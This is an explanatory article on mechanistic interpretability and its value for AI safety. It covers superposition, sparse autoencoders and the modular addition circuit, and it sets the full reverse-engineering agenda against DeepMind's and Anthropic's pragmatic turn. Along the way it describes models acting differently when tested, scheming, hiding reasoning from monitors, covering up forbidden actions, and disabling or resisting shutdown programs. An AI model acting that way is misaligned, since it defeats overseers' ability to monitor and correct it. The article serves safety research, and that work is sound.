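# How Hard It Is to Reverse-Engineer Neural Networks, and What That Would Do for AI Safety

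## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, often billions. People write the outline of the program, and an automatic training process sets the numbers. Chatbots and most other recent AI systems run on neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) takes up researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an engineer has working machine code and wants to recover the logic behind it. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty because, unlike a compiled program, a neural network never had readable source code.

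Many people come to the field from AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Testing a system's outputs shows how it behaved on the test cases, but not how it would behave elsewhere or whether it behaved well for reasons that will still hold there. Someone who could read the computation itself might be able to answer both questions.

### Why training leaves no explanation behind

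A network's numbers are random when training starts. At each step of training a language model, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A formula called the loss measures how badly it did. An algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each number slightly would have reduced the loss, and adjusts all the numbers a little accordingly. After enough repetitions, the network predicts well. Nobody decides what a given number is for, and the process keeps no record of its purpose. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

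A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they differ from input to input. Researchers with access to a model can read every weight and activation exactly and overwrite any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they don't know what the numbers mean.

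Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream, which each layer reads and then adds to:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

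Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list, applies a simple function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, which outputs one number for each token. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

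Because the layers add their results together, a researcher can split a final score into contributions from individual components. The ReLU step makes this hard. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that a chain of k linear layers of width m collapses into one matrix with m² numbers, while the same chain with ReLUs between the layers keeps all k·m² numbers.

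### Splitting, describing and testing

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering, whether of an engine or a network, into three steps: breaking the object into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. If a test fails, the researcher returns to an earlier step.

Neurons seem like the natural parts of a network to study, and some have a clear job, such as detecting curves in images. *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, argued that studying the connections between neurons in image models could reveal meaningful algorithms. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction across many neurons, which is a fixed pattern of some neurons being more active and others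 less. The feature's strength is how far the current activations point along that direction.

The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks, but whether it accurately describes large language models is still disputed. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours stored in two dimensions. Suppose red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, measuring along the red arrow gives 1 and measuring along each of the others gives −½, which a ReLU turns into 0, so the network recovers the colour perfectly. If red and green are both present, measuring along either arrow gives only ½. If all three are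 present, the arrows cancel and every measurement is 0. The method therefore works as long as few features occur at once. It also makes neurons respond to more than one feature. If red lies along the first neuron's axis, the second neuron's activation goes up for green and down for blue.

A sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for undoing such overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Training minimises

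‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths to penalise using many features, and λ sets how heavily. Barez and colleagues explain that the autoencoder could lower this penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every strength in z and lengthening the decoder's arrows to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the arrows. The reconstruction is never exact, and whatever it misses stays unexplained. Dictionaries for large models are also expensive to train.

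To describe a part, researchers usually start with the texts that activate it most. A person or another AI model reads them and proposes what they have in common. The proposed description can easily be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Other experiments produced plausible descriptions for directions that the researchers had picked arbitrarily.

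This is why the third step, intervening on the network, matters. Researchers delete a part (ablation) or replace its activations with those from another input (patching) and watch the output. Suppose the prompt is "the capital of France is". If copying one component's activations from the same prompt about Italy changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. It need not carry the fact that the answer is a city, because both prompts share that. Researchers repeat such tests to assemble a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. The field has not always been strict about testing, and Sharkey and colleagues write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace".

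### A worked example: addition modulo 113

The best-known success is with a network trained only to do addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which equals 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. At first it memorised the training sums, getting them all right but doing poorly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. A lookup table of the training sums could not explain this accuracy, so the team searched the weights for the method the network had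 learned.

A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network had learned trigonometry:

1. The embedding matrix places each input on a circle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The input a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which is the point at angle wa, and b becomes cos(wb), sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into one at angle w(a + b), using the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). A sum that passes 113 has simply gone round the circle, so the subtraction comes free.
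3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For the sum above, the circle with k = 14 gives the right answer, 13, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 21 a score of 0.998. The network adds the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and different wrong answers come close on each circle. If the five counted equally, 13 would score 5 in total and 21 only about 1.4.

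Nanda and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence for this account. First, the weights and activations repeat periodically, in a way that is unlikely to be chance. The embedding matrix has noticeable strength at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them. Second, the matrix that maps neurons to output scores is almost entirely made up of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of its size. Third, a simple formula in a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. Fourth, they intervened on the network, which gives the most persuasive evidence because interventions based on a wrong account would have broken it. Before any intervention, the network's loss on this task was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ (lower is better).

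| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with the fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete every frequency in the output except the five | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Deleting everything that the explanation leaves out made the network better. Deleting what the explanation names made it worse than uniform guessing.

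The account also explained why test scores jumped suddenly. Because the team knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure, throughout the training run, how much of the network's performance came from them. The trigonometric circuit had grown gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while test scores hardly moved. The scores jumped afterwards, as a routine pressure in training towards smaller weights removed the memorised answers.

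Even here the explanation was incomplete. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP and what comes out but, as Yip and colleagues pointed out, not how the neurons turn one into the other. In a close variant of the network, Yip and colleagues found that the neurons jointly estimate the area under a curve, each contributing one rectangle, and that the area is proportional to the cosine in step 3. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, still saw a gap in the explanation of how single neurons combine to produce a solution. In a simpler network without attention that adds modulo 23, they showed that each neuron gives a noisy signal whose errors cancel across the group, much as in a majority vote. Three years after the original result, researchers were still completing the explanation of about the easiest case available.

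The explanation also doesn't automatically apply to a very similar network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed details of the set-up, such as how much the attention layer can vary, and got networks that use another method. These networks average the two points on the circle and identify which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. This method fails when the points are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then at the centre, so the network compensates by using several circles. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle alone and 91.4% with three. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. If so, understanding one network would help more with understanding the next, but researchers would still need the details that differ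 to predict a particular network's errors.

The network is also tiny. Its published dimensions (vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads, 512 neurons) imply about 227,000 weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by present standards, has 8 billion, roughly 35,000 times as many. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods. Circuits of this sort also appear in larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. But that mechanism explains only one of the model's many skills, while the circles explain nearly everything the small network does.

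### Three levels of ambition

"Understanding a network" can therefore mean quite different amounts of work. The most modest aim is to explain one behaviour. The researcher picks a task, collects examples of it, and looks for a circuit that reproduces the model's performance on them. Safety researchers want this when they already suspect a problem, such as a model that gives a deceptive answer or behaves well only when it detects a test. They would like to find the responsible parts, watch them during use and perhaps alter them. But Barez and colleagues note that a circuit that does produce the behaviour can be only one of several that do, so disabling it may not be enough.

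Fully reverse-engineering a model would mean explaining all, or nearly all, of its computation in terms that people can check, which is a much larger undertaking than explaining one part. It could help with safety by revealing problems nobody had thought to look for. A reasonably complete inventory of the model's mechanisms might also show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A test can show that a model has such an ability, but failing to bring it out does not rule it out.

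The most demanding aim is to understand a model well enough to prove that it will meet some standard over a whole range of inputs, including ones nobody has tried. Safety researchers want such guarantees for systems whose failures would be too harmful to discover by experience. A guarantee can concern a single property, so the understanding it requires may be narrower than a full account of the model, but it has to be stricter. An explanation that covers 95% of a computation may satisfy a scientist, but a proof must also establish a limit on what the other 5% can do.

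Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much computation that strictness requires. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and the network copies whatever receives the most weight. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Proving a network's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and this approach is impossible for a language model because it has too many possible inputs to list. A proof that used the network's division into separate pathways took about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. A proof that used more of the explanation took only roughly 2 million operations, but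 its guarantee fell to about 70%.

The loss came from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation treats as noise, not from any drop in the networks' accuracy. These irregularities do little harm in practice, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that the allowance for this worst case can grow quickly from one component to the next, until the proof guarantees nothing.

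## The case for understanding whole networks

Anthropic's founders made interpretability a central part of the company's work from the start. For several years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mainly aimed to fully reverse-engineer networks by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact to produce behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Elhage and colleagues gave the original reasoning in a 2021 paper, quoted by the blogger testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. They noted that people kept discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful abilities in large models, even years after training, and suggested that reverse-engineering might explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built.

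Superposition was an obstacle, and *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explained that the team was trying to resolve it first, as a foundation for the rest, before turning to scale. According to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the team later used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so this was perhaps 3% of the total. The team then began to trace circuits. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, and Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. The team had found a small number of such circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

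Amodei wanted interpretability research to lead to an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, or flaws that let users get round a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems they found, and scan it again. A tool that looks for one suspected fault could not detect such a wide range of problems.

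### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

People argue for looking inside models because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one model answers honestly because training made it honest, and another because it has worked out that people are testing it and will retrain it if it lies. Both will pass every test that the second model recognises as a test. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers are somewhat informative but nobody should depend on them. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal opinion piece, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao similarly argues that understanding the mechanism matters most when behaviour cannot show which explanation is right, as with a model that may be scheming (behaving well while secretly pursuing other goals).

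This premise has since become stronger. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before answering, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Amodei also expected interpretability to settle whether models deceive people or seek power. In April 2025 he saw no solid evidence of either outside somewhat artificial experiments, and he thought a "smoking gun" would most likely come from looking inside the models. By December 2026, as Lindsey records, Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People could see that something had gone wrong without looking inside the models, though investigators did want to know what the models had been "thinking" when they acted.

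Evidence from inside a model is useful only while it stays independent of training. Amodei compares it to a test set, the examples researchers hold back from training to check whether a model has learned to generalize or has only memorized its training examples. If developers train a model to look good on a scan of its internals, they can no longer learn anything from the scan. Repeatedly scanning the model and adjusting its training in response has the same effect more slowly.

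Looking inside a network doesn't require understanding all of it. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. The case for understanding the whole network is that a model can evade such a narrow detector. One commenter on Gao's post argued that selecting against a warning signal favors models whose faults don't trigger it. Deeper understanding should be harder to evade, because researchers could see what had gone wrong and correct the underlying cause. Another commenter raised the extreme case of a model that in effect encrypts its thoughts. A partial explanation can't rule this out, because the hidden reasoning could be in the unexplained part.

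### Prediction and repair

Researchers who know a network's mechanism can also predict what it will do in situations they have not tried. For example, the mechanism in the modular addition networks that average points on a circle showed which sums would be hard to compute with any one circle.

Gao applies this idea to methods for making models safe. The most advanced future systems will probably look very different from current ones, so a method that works today may stop working. Developers who know why it works can judge which changes would break it. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes a program by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears. Gao adds that many of the less ambitious approaches will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

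It is less certain how far such knowledge applies to other networks. In the modular addition work, a modest change in set-up produced networks that used a different method. Gao's case depends on networks sharing more general patterns, and he expects that careful study of small models might reveal some.

His other argument is about finding faults. Programmers often look for an error by adding lines that print a few values and running the program again. Each run gives them a little information, and the picture they build up can be misleading. A debugger lets them pause the program and inspect its state, and they often discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong, including some they hadn't known they were making. Gao likens testing a model from outside to printing values, and he wants the equivalent of a debugger for models.

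There is some evidence that interpretability tools help find the causes of a model's faults. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Debugging is therefore a good reason to study causes inside a network, but it is only a weak reason to understand the whole network, because finding the cause of one fault doesn't require understanding everything else. Lindsey in fact cites the growing demand for such investigations as a reason Anthropic has recently turned towards work with nearer-term uses.

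### Measuring progress, and the objection that the goal is impossible

A research programme with a distant goal needs some way to tell whether it is getting closer. Gao thinks full reverse-engineering has good measures, and describes two kinds:

- To test explanations of features, researchers predict each feature's activations from its written explanation alone, put the predictions in place of the real activations, and see how much worse the model performs.
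- To test a circuit, they use a procedure called causal scrubbing. They replace activations in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and check that the model still performs as well.

Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests. Gao takes this calmly because it leaves the field plenty of room to improve on them. But a test can't show which method is better when they all score zero, so researchers have to use weaker tests and tighten them over time. Gao sees an incentive problem here, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

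Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with a well-known 2022 study of how a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit in that study contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and left out the MLP layers. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the resulting circuit fully in a day. The new circuits also pass a slightly stricter test. Gao acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because his team trained new models designed to have few connections, while the 2022 study explained a model that already existed. Even in the new models, neurons chosen at random are generally much harder to understand than those in the circuits the team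 isolated.

Gao does not expect this technique to work on the largest models. He proposes using it to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learning from that how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible, and calls the attempt a big bet with a payoff that is hard to beat.

One commenter thought the bet hopeless as stated. If full understanding means that a person could answer any question about the system, it is out of reach, because models absorb far more detail about the world than a person can hold. A weaker goal would let the person take as long as necessary and study only the details relevant to each question, but they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Even good but uncertain answers are difficult to get, because when researchers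 delete one component, others often take over its work, and some attention heads suppress the answer that the rest of the network promotes. The commenter added that settling for such answers is no longer an especially ambitious goal.

The objection and the argument for full understanding both rest on the fact that any unexplained part of a network might change the meaning of the explained part. Gao's supporters therefore want to explain everything, while the commenter expects that nobody will. Even so, the commenter wants research like Gao's to continue, partly because much of it seems more likely to apply to future systems that differ greatly from today's.

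### Discoveries that nobody can plan

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has defended ambitious research on different grounds. He was responding to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), in which Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving away from full reverse-engineering and would choose work by its expected impact. Ngo argued that choosing work this way steers researchers away from important scientific discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In his view, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before working them out, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years would have made choosing by impact even worse. Ngo thought that much of AI safety research no longer even aspired to solve the problem, although he considered DeepMind's approach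 more principled than most of what he was criticising.

Another participant answered that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who believes such work can greatly reduce the risks from AI should generally prefer it. Someone agreed in a further reply, and left open whether searching for deeper breakthroughs would achieve more or waste a lot of time. Someone else pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo responded that the early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that their successors put this aside to pursue scores that were easier to measure.

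Interpretability has produced some unplanned benefits of the kind Ngo has in mind. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford post, mentions induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Their discovery led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. These benefits made AI systems more capable but not obviously safer. Ngo's argument also supports curiosity in general more than full reverse-engineering, which is a fixed goal that a curious researcher might abandon for something more interesting. Newton also had no deadline, while AI safety researchers may have one.

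### A better outlook and more labour

Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied neurons in image models with Olah and was long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he writes that the outlook may be "far better than I'd feared".

Cammarata's argument challenges Anthropic's approach of untangling a network before studying it. If networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, researchers learn almost nothing from seeing which ones share a neuron, so they have to untangle the network first. They usually do this by studying a sparse autoencoder's features instead of the neurons. Cammarata believes that he and much of the field misread the early evidence for arbitrary packing. In his account, things usually share a neuron because they are related. One neuron first responded to the letters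 "iy". During training it also began to respond to "diy", and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. If this is typical, researchers can skip the untangling and study the network itself, following its neurons and connections and testing their explanations by experiment. They would also avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. He bases it partly on a preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations, counted separately) in one language model have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026) lend it some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which came out of a programme at Anthropic. They too found neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed, and used them to help uncover hidden behaviours in altered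 models. Others are unconvinced. Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda disputes the conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

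Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be about right. A person can name most of the parts in an engine without knowing how they work together. Similarly, readable neurons would let researchers list a network's parts easily, but most of the work of understanding the network would remain.

Cammarata expects AI agents to help with that work by running experiments "at agentic scale". His colleagues have started doing this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use agents to write descriptions of neurons and then test how well the descriptions predict when the neurons activate. Using agents changes the case for full reverse-engineering more than any other recent development, because a task that would take people centuries might be practical for a very large number of agents. It also makes Gao's measures more important, because agents can produce explanations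 much faster than people can read them, and only a strict automatic test would show which ones to keep.

### Amodei's race, checked against the calendar

Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, or sometime between 2030 and 2035, it would become a true MRI for AI, reliable even for very advanced systems.

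The forecast about capability has held up well so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, the company's systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI.

Interpretability has advanced too, but probably not enough for the 2027 goal. Anthropic can now translate some of a model's internal activity into plain language, but its formal target for 2026 was much lower than Amodei's. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in February the company planned to use interpretability so that it "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by 1 October. The company had only moderate confidence in this part of the plan, and warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time before release. In October it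 reported that all its recent system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks, included evidence from interpretability. It gave no figure for how many problems interpretability had caught that behavioural tests had missed, and it retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. Including this evidence in every recent system card is real progress from 2025, but it falls well short of reliably detecting most problems. Because the team now has other priorities, any success in 2027 will probably come from narrower tools than a scan of the whole network.

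Amodei's date for the full MRI is still years away, and the timing was always the awkward part of his case. By his own estimates, powerful AI could arrive about two to nine years before the MRI. He hoped that restricting exports of advanced chips to China would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He also doubted that companies would slow down even then, because so much money was at stake. He argued that the race is still "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance lets developers diagnose more of a model's problems. If his dates are right, developers will have to judge the first of these very powerful systems while only partly understanding how they work.

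## The case for settling for partial understanding

If developers will only partly understand the first very powerful systems anyway, researchers can try to make that understanding as useful as possible. People who take this view think interpretability tools can already help to find, explain or change particular behaviours without a complete account of the model. Two leading teams announced a move in this direction, Google DeepMind's in December 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026.

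### What Google DeepMind's team gave up

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. It had always hoped its work would eventually make AI safer, but in practice it had focused on understanding models deeply. It now chooses problems by how much they matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) go well. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five, because AGI might arrive that soon. The new programme extends beyond mechanistic interpretability to include changing a model's activations without explaining them, and explaining a model's behaviour without looking inside it.

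Slow progress was one reason for the change. The team saw useful partial results in the field, but near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far off. Superposition can spread a feature across several layers as well as many neurons. Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error, and there is no sign that it will go away. When researchers delete a component, others can take over its work, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Some researchers have trained networks that are readable by design, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for the largest models.

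More capable models had also made the task harder. The modular addition network produces its answer in a single pass, whereas an agent writes a long text one token at a time, choosing each token partly at random and reading it back in before choosing the next. It also calls outside programs and reacts to the results. Even a full explanation of how it chose one token would not explain how thousands of such choices added up to a decision. The randomness also prevents standard techniques from tracing how a small change in one place affects the output. The DeepMind team found that most existing methods work poorly on this kind of behaviour, where many of the important safety questions now arise.

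But the same models gave researchers much more to study. People had speculated for years that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour as a result, but hardly anyone had observed this before 2025. Researchers had also got better at deliberately training faults into models, which lets them check a proposed explanation against a known answer.

The team suspects that networks contain some readable structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Past successes came from the readable structure, and researchers have made little progress on the rest. If this rough picture is right, the first part of the work is worth far more than the last, and it makes sense to stop early. The picture is less reassuring about rare or hidden dangers, because nobody knows whether those would come from the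 readable structure. The team is willing to ignore the messy part or to put a limit on how much it can matter. Gross and colleagues' proofs show how much work it can take to establish such a limit, even for tiny networks.

### A distant goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

The DeepMind team thinks researchers can easily fool themselves into believing they are making progress. To guard against this, it suggests that researchers start with a distant goal, which it calls a North Star. The goal usually concerns future models, so they can't test it directly. They instead pick a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models to track progress towards the goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that the goal had come closer. The team gives several examples and acknowledges their weaknesses.

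| Distant goal | Proxy task | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress this behaviour in a current model | The intervention might itself cause the bad behaviour that then appears |
| Find hidden goals in powerful systems | Train a goal into a model and have people who don't know it look for it | In one exercise the searchers' data included some of the suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could succeed |
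| Detect deception by future systems | Catch a current model lying, for instance about tests it faked | The examples might not be real deception |

Any proxy can also fail when people optimize for it too hard. A lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score very well and miss all strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how doing well on the task might stop serving the goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

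Researchers should try the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, and using a steering vector, which is a direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They should develop something more elaborate only if these fail.

In the team's own example, a model solving a series of maths problems learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even after being told to allow the shutdown, which looks like self-preservation. The team studied this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro and started with the model's written reasoning, because looking inside such a large model is expensive. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When the team added to the prompt that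 shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, and the team ended its investigation. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

None of this required a circuit or a feature. The team says it used to consider methods that look inside a model inherently more rigorous than methods that don't. It now thinks that both kinds can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove a hypothesis and combining several sources of evidence.

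The procedure still lets researchers follow their curiosity for a set period, ideally about two weeks, after which they must find an objective test of whatever turned up. One project that the team supervised compared a model before and after it was trained to reason at length. The two versions' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the older version could backtrack reasonably well. They guessed that it already had the skill but was bad at judging when to use it. To test this, they had the older version write the text and used the newer one only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the newer version's performance. The researchers' guess explains something important about reasoning models and led to a prediction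 that could have failed, though it leaves nearly all of the computation unexplained.

The team is more doubtful about exploring very small or artificial models, because the quirks of these models may not appear in the largest ones. It doesn't rule out such projects but wants a more convincing link to a long-term goal. Gao's plan to start with a readable equivalent of GPT-1 would have to meet that standard.

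### How Neel Nanda's view changed

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was also the first author of the modular addition study. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) says the field was long guided by the hope of reverse-engineering a model so fully that people could say for sure it contained no deception. He now considers this a narrow view of how interpretability could help.

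Two experiences influenced Nanda. The first was his team's work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team spent about six months trying to improve how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much from it. Nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would let anyone do. The team learned more once it asked what the technique was good for. It found that autoencoders helped suggest unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for. The second experience was Anthropic's success in making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested, which took only a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. Nanda thought the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had contributed nothing useful to that result.

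Nanda now says that interpretability will not solve safety by itself, but that it can help other areas in many ways. For example, suppose a company catches its model putting a serious security hole into important monitoring code. The model might be malicious or merely confused, and Nanda expects that nobody will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. He considers producing such an account a very tractable problem.

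He has exchanged a low chance of a very large benefit for a high chance of a medium one. That isn't necessarily a better bet. With made-up numbers, a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit worth 10 are both worth 5 on average. The exchange makes sense if the chance of full success has become very small, or if success would probably come too late. Nanda's team has argued that both are true. The exchange also relies on other safety methods to solve most of the problem, since interpretability would provide only a medium benefit.

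### Anthropic's change a year later

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is a much shorter horizon than DeepMind's ten years. Lindsey's general reason is that present-day safety work needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

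One specific worry is that developers will find it harder to monitor models with black-box methods. These methods use only what a model reads and writes, including its written reasoning. Typically, one AI model reviews another's actions and reasoning and tries to stop it before it does harm. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, the reviewer will see less of that thinking. Besides the finding about Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's statement, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

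The result for Mythos 5.2 concerns the ability to solve hard problems silently, which a model may do without hiding anything. The ability matters even if no model has yet misused it, because monitoring is a defence against models that might hide something. Lindsey's team is responding by improving and testing white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly.

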